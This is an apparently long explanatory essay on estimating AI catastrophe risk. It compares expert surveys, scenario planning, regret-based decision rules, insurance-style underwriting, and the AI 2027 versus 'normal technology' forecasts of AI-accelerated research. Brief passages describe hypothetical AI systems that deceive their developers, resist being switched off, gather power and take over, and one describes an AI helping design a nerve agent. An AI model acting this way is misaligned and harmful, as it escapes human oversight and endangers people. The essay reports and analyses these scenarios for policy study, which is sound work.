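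Some headlines report which policies researchers favour, and these results can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% might want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment, while someone who puts it at 20% might oppose one for fear that a less careful rival would take the lead. The majority for "slowing or stopping" could also include very few people who want to stop. The result still matters to a government considering a slowdown.

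### How much harm counts

The experts in the Delphi study seem much more alarmed than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey. The Delphi experts gave their highest probability of catastrophe, 21.5% by late 2030, to "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI that can deceive people, design weapons or copy itself. But the median expert on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, gave a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

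Much of this seventyfold gap probably comes from the studies' different thresholds. LEAP counted only events that kill more than 800 million people. The Delphi study counted events that cause at least a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. A loss of $100 billion is less than the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and LEAP would class it only as "major harm".

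Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss. The 21.5% may therefore include many futures in which AI does enormous damage but kills few people.

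It would also be a mistake to picture 18 separate disasters, each with at least a 10% chance of happening. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

within five years. But the study's categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between companies or countries, is largely a cause of the other risks. If all the categories described the same few events, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%.

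These forecasts assume that companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. The experts also considered a future with practical safeguards. In that future, they still gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic, and all 24 more than a 5% chance. The comparison shows that the experts expected safeguards to help, which is the sort of information Michael Nielsen found missing from p(doom).

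The summit poll has a much higher threshold, but its respondents interpreted it in different ways. One put extinction below 10% and gave a significant chance to permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if people as they exist now were gone. The poll's question about extinction also didn't mention AI, so the 25% covers extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war.

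The surveys also give different pictures depending on whether we compare medians or means. AI Impacts' median is 5%, but its mean is 16.2% because some respondents gave very high answers. The summit attendees look five times as worried as the AI researchers if we compare medians, but only about twice as worried if we compare means. The Delphi figures are means, so comparing them with AI Impacts' 5% is misleading even before considering the threshold.

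### How the question affects the answer

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part in its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Dietterich read the questions and declined. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which he didn't take for granted. He thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

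Anyone who reports a conditional probability as an overall one makes this mistake, but the mistake doesn't explain the 5%, because that question asked about "future AI advances" in general and didn't require respondents to assume that such a machine would exist. Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to answer. Researchers who have never thought about extinction may hesitate to write zero when a survey asks about it, and choose a small round number instead. He doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody had asked them to justify their answers.

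The format of a question can greatly change the probabilities people give. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a test that the institute published in 2023. When the question asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1-in-X" chance and gave the probabilities of other events as examples, the median was one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. The examples may have pulled people's answers down too far, so the test doesn't show which figure is better. AI researchers may be less easily swayed than other people, but a median of 5% is weak evidence unless the respondents would give a similar answer in another format.

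Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in AI Impacts' survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it, what the AI could do, or when it would exist. A more detailed question would be easier to interpret but would cover fewer of the ways things could go wrong. Grace replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Some critics suspected that AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organisations had influenced the questions. Grace pointed out that she had written one of the best collections of arguments against expecting AI to kill everyone.

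O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, because they think it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The first objection seems right, since expertise in building AI isn't expertise in forecasting its effects. But the gap between the mean and the median in AI Impacts' results does show that views vary. The UCL team's open question avoids prompting people to think of extinction, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. Asking the open question first and the probability afterwards would provide both kinds of information.

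### Who answers

The lowest estimate among the 59 respondents to the summit poll was 5%, the same as the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023. We should expect this from a meeting about threats to humanity, since few people who think the danger is negligible would spend their careers on it. The published results also include only attendees who agreed to share their answers.

The effect can be stronger still among people who come to hear about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University, using a version of AI Impacts' question. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, more than three times the AI researchers' mean. Self-selection may explain some of the difference, but so may two more years of AI progress, a list of ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in, and an added note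 about AI development continuing "unimpeded".

A self-selected group can still be right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey in which three quarters of respondents gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to match people across the board would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers such views fairly common in the AI safety community. The respondents' median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate, which is a reason not to dismiss them as alarmists, though it doesn't confirm their fears.

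Selection can also lead surveys to understate concern. A researcher who comes to believe that AI will probably destroy humanity may stop building it, and would then be missing from a survey of people who recently published AI papers. People whose careers depend on AI may also find it uncomfortable to think their work is dangerous. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial stake in the technology they are assessing. This advice applies to their own respondents, three quarters of whom said their jobs mostly involved AI.

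Only a small minority of the people contacted for each of the two large surveys responded. About one in seven answered AI Impacts. The UCL team emailed 99,516 authors and reports a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and only 4.3% of those emailed are in the final analysis. Half of those who answered AI Impacts put the risk at 5% or more. If everyone who didn't answer would have put it below 5%, the share among all those invited would be only about 7%. This assumption is deliberately extreme, but it shows why thousands of responses don't guarantee a representative result.

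In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace argues that this is unlikely to have affected the risk estimates much. The invitation was vague about the subject, so people who worried about extinction had little special reason to respond, and AI safety researchers were only a small fraction of the sample. This answers part of the objection well, but a vague invitation couldn't prevent someone like Dietterich from leaving after seeing the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that junior researchers were more likely to respond, and noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. These refusals don't all bias the result in the same direction, so the size of the bias is hard to guess.

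### Familiarity with safety ideas

Field surveyed 111 experts to see whether their disagreement comes from what they know and believe about AI safety. The experts fell into two groups. One sees AI as a tool that people can control, and the other sees it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Large majorities can agree about safety without resolving that difference. For example, the 78% who agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks" could include people who put the risk at one in ten and others who put it at one in ten thousand.

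Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to keep running and gather resources. Carlsmith and others rely on this argument. The experts least familiar with ideas like this were also the least concerned about AI risk, so Field suggested that communication about safety should begin by explaining the basic concepts.

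Intelligibberish presents the view that most researchers don't worry about existential risk because they have never studied it. Someone who has spent years making image classifiers more accurate may never have had a reason to ask whether a more capable system would resist being switched off. If ignorance does explain the lack of concern, a sceptical majority is weak evidence about the strength of the arguments.

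But concern could also lead people to learn the concepts. Researchers who are already worried will read about AI safety and pick up its vocabulary, while those who find the premise implausible will spend their time on something else. Similarly, people who can explain an astrological chart are probably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but we don't take this as evidence for astrology. Some researchers may also know the argument for instrumental convergence without knowing its name, so asking about the term partly measures whether they belong to the community that uses it.

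Both explanations could be true, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between them. A better test would be to randomly assign some researchers to study the arguments, then compare how much their estimates and everyone else's change. The adversarial collaboration provides a little evidence, since its sceptics studied the case for concern at length and hardly changed their estimates. But their views were already firm, so a researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might react more strongly.

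## Planning for several futures without trusting any probability

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI range from almost zero to more than three quarters, and governments have to act without knowing which is right. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should leave such numbers out of their decisions. If two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act before asking for their evidence. They think governments should also ask for evidence behind estimates of extinction risk, especially before restricting what people may do, for example by banning companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify.

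### Three ways to justify a number

Most estimates of risk come from past frequencies. A car insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might change by 20% if it used different records, but that is still accurate enough to set a premium. Political events are harder to estimate because it is less clear which past events are similar. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared an exit with other forced changes of currency, countries leaving treaties, or failed negotiations in general. For extinction caused by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. None of these shows whether anyone can build superhuman AI or keep control of it, which are the main things in doubt.

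A reliable theory can make up for missing records. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin the world's harvests. Theories about AI are much weaker. Several forecasts assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and rely on a guess about how much that is. Even if the assumption and the guess were both right, they wouldn't show whether people would lose control.

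That leaves personal judgement as a basis for estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons, hoping for quantitative models, but found speculation. Some participants suggested that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

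Forecasters who habitually exaggerate rare dangers can still have good records, so pointing to a record, as forecasters often do, may not answer such doubts. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

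These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters disagree about only one event in a hundred, and averaging the scores makes the difference hard to see. Looking only at the rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, we should suspect that the forecasts were too high, because correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. But even someone who passed this test with floods and bank failures might judge extinction risk badly, so the lack of comparable events is a more serious problem than the scoring rules.

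Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how people use these probabilities. Multiplying even a 1% chance by billions of lives seems to justify almost any policy, including a halt to AI development, even if the 1% is a guess. People also interpret the numbers differently. Lina Khan, who then chaired America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for a figure about a thousand times lower. They don't object to forecasts of AI's test results or economic effects, because those can soon be checked against what happens.

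### The weighting behind a decision

A government that ignores every estimate still has to decide how seriously to take the risk. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Halving a 0.2% chance of that disaster saves $10 billion on average, so the safeguard is worth buying if the chance is higher than 0.2%. A government that accepts these figures and still refuses is acting as though the chance were lower, even if it has never estimated the chance. It might have other reasons, such as doubting that the safeguard would work, but then it should defend those.

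Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. They therefore examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside reasons why they might underestimate it. This is a respectable rule for a liberal government, and it settles what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. But in practice it has the same effect as a low estimate, and it exposes people to a risk they never agreed to take.

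Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society slowly, also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, a claim they planned to defend in a later essay. A reader objected that someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk isn't in a good position to say which policies would raise it. Instead of restrictions, they recommend policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

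### Futures without likelihoods

These two requirements lead to *scenario planning*, which means testing plans against several possible futures, often without assigning them probabilities. In 2023, the economist Anton Korinek published an early example for AI with three scenarios. In one, AI raises productivity much as earlier technologies did. In the others, it becomes able to do all human work, either within 20 years or within five.

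Governments now use the method too. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, gives officials five futures for testing their policies, without estimating how likely each one is. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so a department can add its own policy to each one and ask what would change.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has used its scenarios to choose policies. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five futures, from an AI winter to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The centre says its team started with 25 factors that could change an important decision and cut them to nine, mostly by dropping factors that were largely causes or effects of the others. The team dropped job losses, for example, because these depend on how capable AI becomes. The remaining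 nine include whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast, whether America's leading developer is less than a year ahead of China's, and whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios as year-by-year stories, each with two endings. To develop them, the team started with nine yes-or-no questions, which have 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts. They didn't invite anyone who worked for an AI company.

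| Scenario | What happens | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs short and AI agents stay unreliable | Cheap, modest tools spread through daily life | Researchers break the safeguards on a downloadable model, and hackers use the altered versions for a wave of cyberattacks |
| Big AI | A few American companies control capable agents that still need supervision | European and community-built models offer an alternative | American companies suspend services in Europe to resist regulation |
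| Arms Race | The United States and China compete for a decisive advantage | Several powers reach a tense balance | China invades Taiwan |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident leads governments to cooperate | A worldwide licensing system keeps AI safe, but a few firms dominate | Trust fades and the pause in development becomes unstable |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own research and improves very quickly | Science and medicine advance rapidly under shared rules | AI systems gather power and people lose control |

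The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves and in whether one developer or many control it. Takeoff is the clearest example of a future with superhuman AI, and Plateau of one without it.

The team considered giving the scenarios likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think through each possibility and the decisions that could lead there. It still judged likelihood when it discarded combinations as implausible, which in effect gave them a probability near zero. For instance, it dropped every future with an arms race but no automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority unless it could automate AI research. It also left out a future in which powerful downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, not because it thought this unlikely but because it considered misuse more relevant to policy.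 The ten endings therefore aren't a fair sample of what might happen, and readers can't assume that each has a one-in-ten chance.

Scenarios without probabilities are also hard to update. In the Plateau story, progress has largely stalled by late 2026. But the Government Office for Science reports that the length of the software tasks leading models could complete about half the time rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Progress could still stall later, but a forecaster who had given Plateau a probability would now lower it. Someone with an unweighted list can only keep the scenario, drop it or rewrite it. Manifund's page about the project's funding, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, describes how the Centre's staff revise their stories.

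### Policies that survive all five

A *robust measure* does acceptably well in every future considered. For the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* (2026), seven staff members scored more than 40 possible European policies for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged how each policy would perform in the five scenarios, and kept the 20 that held up best.

AI-powered cyber defence, for example, would help protect power grids and government networks from cheap, widespread attacks in Plateau and from much more dangerous ones in Arms Race and Takeoff. Hiring technical experts into government also helps in every scenario, because officials who don't understand AI can't tell good outside advice from bad. The Centre for Future Generations mentions a 500-page Dutch report on AI that took three and a half years to write and never discussed large language models.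 A third policy is to develop ways to check whether countries are keeping an AI agreement. These would be essential in Arms Race and Diplomacy and less useful in Plateau, but a quiet period would be a good time to develop them.

Half of the 20 policies reach well beyond AI. A unified capital market and more secure energy supplies would benefit Europe whatever happened to AI, so they do well in this sort of test. That makes them easy to defend, but it also means a list of robust measures can contain a lot of ordinary good government and relatively little protection against a particular danger.

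The test also works against measures that matter in only one future, such as an emergency plan for shutting down data centres, which might be worthless in Plateau but vital in Takeoff. The Centre acknowledges that it favoured robust and politically feasible options over ones tied to a single scenario. It also warns governments against choosing only some of the 20 policies, because many depend on each other, but its staff scored them one at a time and admit that their method doesn't capture these connections. Governments usually adopt only part of such a list, so the scores don't show how Europe would fare if it adopted, say, only five of the policies.

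### Choosing by regret

Planners often have to choose between a measure that helps somewhat in every future and one that helps a great deal in only one. They can compare such measures by *regret*, which is how much less a choice achieves than the best choice would have achieved in the same future. In the table below, general defences include cybersecurity and disease monitoring, and specialised research is research on how to control superhuman AI. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

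| | Payoff without arrival | Payoff with arrival | Regret without arrival | Regret with arrival | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General defences | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 | **4** |
| Specialised safety research | −1 | 9 | 5 | 0 | **5** |
| Nothing | 0 | −10 | 4 | 19 | **19** |

If superhuman AI arrives, specialised research has the best payoff, 9. A planner who chose general defences gets 5, so their regret is 4. If superhuman AI doesn't arrive, a planner who chose specialised research gets −1 when they could have had 4, so their regret is 5. A planner who wants to minimise their worst regret will therefore choose general defences, without needing to estimate the probability of either future.

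A planner who maximises expected value does need one. If *p* is the probability of arrival, the expected payoffs are

General defences: 4(1 − *p*) + 5*p* = 4 + *p*

Specialised research: −1(1 − *p*) + 9*p* = −1 + 10*p*

These are equal when *p* is 5/9, or about 56%. Specialised research is better above that figure and general defences are better below it. Doing nothing is always worse than general defences. Even this planner doesn't need a precise forecast, since someone who puts the chance of arrival at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% would both choose general defences.

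Narayanan and Kapoor's requirement that a policy should help even if the risk is negligible would rule out specialised research here, because its payoff is −1 if superhuman AI doesn't arrive. It would do so even if arrival were 99% certain, although specialised research would then have an expected payoff of 8.9 and general defences only about 5. The requirement is sensible while arrival seems unlikely, but it sacrifices a lot of expected payoff if arrival becomes likely.

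Most governments can do some of each. If payoffs rise in proportion to spending, spending 56% on general defences and 44% on specialised research reduces the worst regret to about 2.2, roughly half that of either option alone. (The 56% appears twice because both calculations balance a possible regret of 5 against a possible regret of 4.) The mixture's payoff is 1.8 without arrival and 6.8 with it, each about 2.2 below the best choice in hindsight.

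Without probabilities, the answer depends heavily on the payoffs, which can be just as uncertain. The Centre for Future Generations considers safety research valuable even in Plateau, partly because methods that stop people from removing a model's safeguards would still help there. If we accept this and change the −1 to 1, specialised research's worst regret falls to 3, and specialised research replaces general defences as the recommended choice. The expected-value threshold also falls, but only from 56% to 43%.

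Under this rule, adding an option that no planner would choose can change which of the other options they should choose. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme with a payoff of −20 without arrival and 12 with it. Its worst regret is 24, so no planner following the rule would choose it. But the best payoff with arrival is now 12, which raises the worst regret from general defences to 7 and leaves that from specialised research at 5. The planner should now switch to specialised research because of a programme they have rejected. Expected value doesn't have this defect. Regret is useful for finding where a plan could go badly wrong, but it would be unwise to base the final choice on it.

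### Storytellers and underwriters

None of these methods can account for a disaster that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) see this as the main weakness of current work on AI risk, and note that people tend to assume that the worst thing they have experienced is the worst that can happen. They propose that storytellers write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, perhaps with the help of war games or AI. Insurance underwriters, who estimate risks for a living, would then judge how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.

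The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. In one official exercise, insurers had to imagine that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. The instructions gave the size of the bomb, the direction of the wind and the neighbourhoods in its path. Each insurer then estimated what it would owe for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has happened, so the insurers couldn't look up the answer in their records.

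Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and spreads it through New York subway cars carrying 5,000 people. The agency running the process would collect the underwriters' estimates, multiply each story's expected frequency by its expected loss, and add the results to the expected losses from disasters that have already happened. Suppose the underwriters expect one catastrophe to happen once in 500 years and cost $200 billion, and another to happen once in 2,000 years and cost $1 trillion. The expected losses are $400 million and $500 million a year. An analyst who considered only past disasters would miss both. The agency would publish the stories and estimates, then commission another story.

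Separating the two jobs is meant to prevent panic as well as complacency. Each added detail can make a vivid story feel more likely even though it makes the story less likely. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story should find it easier to call it nearly impossible. A detailed story also shows where people could prevent the disaster. In the subway example, an AI company might notice the terrorist's requests and alert the security services, who could then check laboratories for the materials.

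However, the Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of this work. The insurers estimated what the bombing would cost, but nobody asked them how likely it was. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can reliably answer that kind of question for AI, and underwriters have no special data on it. Carpenter and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that errors in underwriters' loss estimates average out to zero. To show how underwriters could calm an anxious public, they also assume that underwriters make smaller errors about larger imagined disasters. A bias shared by the whole profession would make the first assumption false, and there is little evidence for the second.

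The probability of a single story is also useful only if the story stands for a family of similar attacks, since a bombing at that exact corner and minute has practically no chance of happening. Somebody then has to decide which attacks belong to the family and avoid counting any twice. Underwriters can price a poisoned subway, but it's hard to see how they would price human extinction. Even so, a specific story is easier to criticize than a bare p(doom). Critics can argue that the police would have noticed the terrorist earlier, or that fewer people would have died, and the estimate can change accordingly.

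### Why a budget needs weights

Carpenter and colleagues bring probabilities back in because scenarios alone can't meet all of a government's needs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and concluded that scenarios without numbers aren't enough to set defensible limits on risk or settle trade-offs between policies. For example, the Centre for Future Generations recommends a significant increase in public funding for AI safety science, but a finance minister can't work out from its five unweighted scenarios whether the increase should be €100 million or €10 billion.

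Suppose that spending another €1 billion would prevent €20 billion of damage in Takeoff and achieve nothing in the other four scenarios. On average, the money is well spent only if Takeoff is more than 5% likely. But minimising the worst regret doesn't take probability into account. The minister would regret losing €1 billion if Takeoff never came, and would regret missing a net gain of €19 billion if it did, so following the rule means spending the money even if Takeoff has a one-in-a-million chance.

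## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two forecasts and their shared proposals

Whether to give Takeoff a 5% or a 50% chance depends mostly on how fast AI can improve. Two groups published opposite answers in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two co-authors, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to be more like electricity or the internet, which changed societies over decades while people stayed in charge.

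### A company that automates its own research

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents and uses them to build their successors. By March 2027 the agents program better than any human, and OpenBrain runs enough copies to match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms still improve only about four times as fast as they would with human staff alone, because experiments need scarce chips and programming is only part of research. Later agents are also better than people at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. By September the algorithms are improving about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, and superintelligence follows within months.

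The story has two endings, which split after OpenBrain finds evidence that its best system is deceiving it. In one, the company presses on because it fears losing to China, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down, switches to systems whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control.

The mechanism works quickly because the AI company is the first to use its own systems. A hospital might take ten years to trust a new system, but OpenBrain can give one to its researchers on the day it is ready.

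### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of an AI method from the building of products, the decision to use them, and the slow changes in organisations and law that make them productive. Faster invention need not speed up the later stages. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained the workers. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a comparison of the two forecasts, traces the emphasis on these later stages to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on how the spread of technology affects competition between great powers.

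The need for safety slows deployment further. A widely used American program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Problems like this often appear only in use, so developers have to learn from one cautious deployment before attempting the next. For example, a driverless car company can build a safety record only as quickly as it can safely put its cars on the road.

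Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as engines took over most physical work. In the future they describe, people keep control partly because firms are liable for what their systems do. Firms limit what an AI can access, monitor it and install automatic shut-offs, and more and more human work consists of supervising machines.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the AI 2027 team confuses a system's capability with its power to change the world. Even an AI that improved its own design would lack real-world data, permission and customers. The AI 2027 team replies that tools are adopted slowly because people must learn to use them and reorganise their work around them, whereas an AI that could learn a job as well as the best human would do most of the adapting itself.

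The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone built and deployed such AI within a decade, the results would not be normal at all, but they doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory. So the dispute is largely about whether and when such AI will arrive, which is the same kind of question as Ruth's in the first section.

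### How much AI has sped up AI research

The AI 2027 team has moved its dates several times, first later and then earlier. The dates in the table are for different milestones, so they don't form a single series. An *automated coder* is AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team working without AI.

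| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Median dates for strong AGI: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031, Larsen 2031 |
| November 2025 | Same milestone: 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The team expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down |

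Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, attributed the April change mainly to AI completing longer programming tasks than they had expected. By August they had less confidence in that evidence, since nobody knows how long the tasks an AI can complete must be before it can replace a programmer. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers inside AI companies.

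The last change was a response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculate that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, putting this measure five months ahead of the AI 2027 schedule.

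That was a sudden reversal. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. AI's contribution to AI research was much further behind, at about 17% of the prediction. Some of the jump since then must be real, but a quantity that goes from far behind schedule to ahead of it in nine months is probably also hard to measure.

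METR's estimate is uncertain too. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At 1.1, a year's progress would take eleven months, which hardly anyone would notice. Most of the tests also have clear right answers. METR considered other evidence more informative, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted it.

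Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that, judging by public models alone, one could still argue that ability had jumped once without any lasting acceleration. Anthropic's unreleased models make that harder to believe. Mowshowitz was surprised only that others were surprised. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Several well-known forecasters moved their dates after the report, but they all reacted to the same evidence, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

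### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be going. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training, and AI research mainly speeds up the algorithms. Suppose that algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally. To double the total without any change in the growth of computing power, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast:

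½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Finding better algorithms also takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so three times the progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for other assumptions and gets a range of four to nine times. She then adjusts for ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her guess to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

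This calculation could support either forecast. Getting only twice the progress from ten times the labour suggests that the bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise are real. But *AI 2027* included such bottlenecks from the start, and in its scenario the labour of a whole city of programmers produces only a fourfold gain. The AI 2027 view depends on better models continuing to add labour faster than ideas get harder to find. If they do, Cotra warns, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

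In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one of the skills that would decide this. They call it experimental *research taste*, meaning how well someone chooses experiments for a given problem and draws conclusions from them. In eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert described each experiment, and a separate AI agent did the programming. Each model or expert had 40 hours on one chip. The researchers measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best human attempt.

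Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, reaching expert scores 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout.

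Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for originality, but found no component new to the research literature in any of the models' 540 final submissions. They found none in the human submissions either, so the tasks may not have called for invention. The models had a more revealing weakness in judging whether a result was real. The best experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas one leading model rarely repeated an experiment. When the researchers withheld the scoring method, which is usually unavailable in real research, two models' efficiency fell by about half. That test covered only four tasks, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

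Putting the three-month trend into the AI Futures Project's model moves its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raises the chance of superintelligence before 2030 from 46% to 69%. This assumes that skills the test doesn't measure, such as choosing a problem worth solving, improve just as fast. In a second model that Jaffe and Sherburn tried, progress can sustain itself across most of the plausible range of assumptions if AI runs the entire laboratory. Automating the last third of the work may matter more than automating the first two thirds, because if a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under the more favourable half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

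### A small mark on the economy

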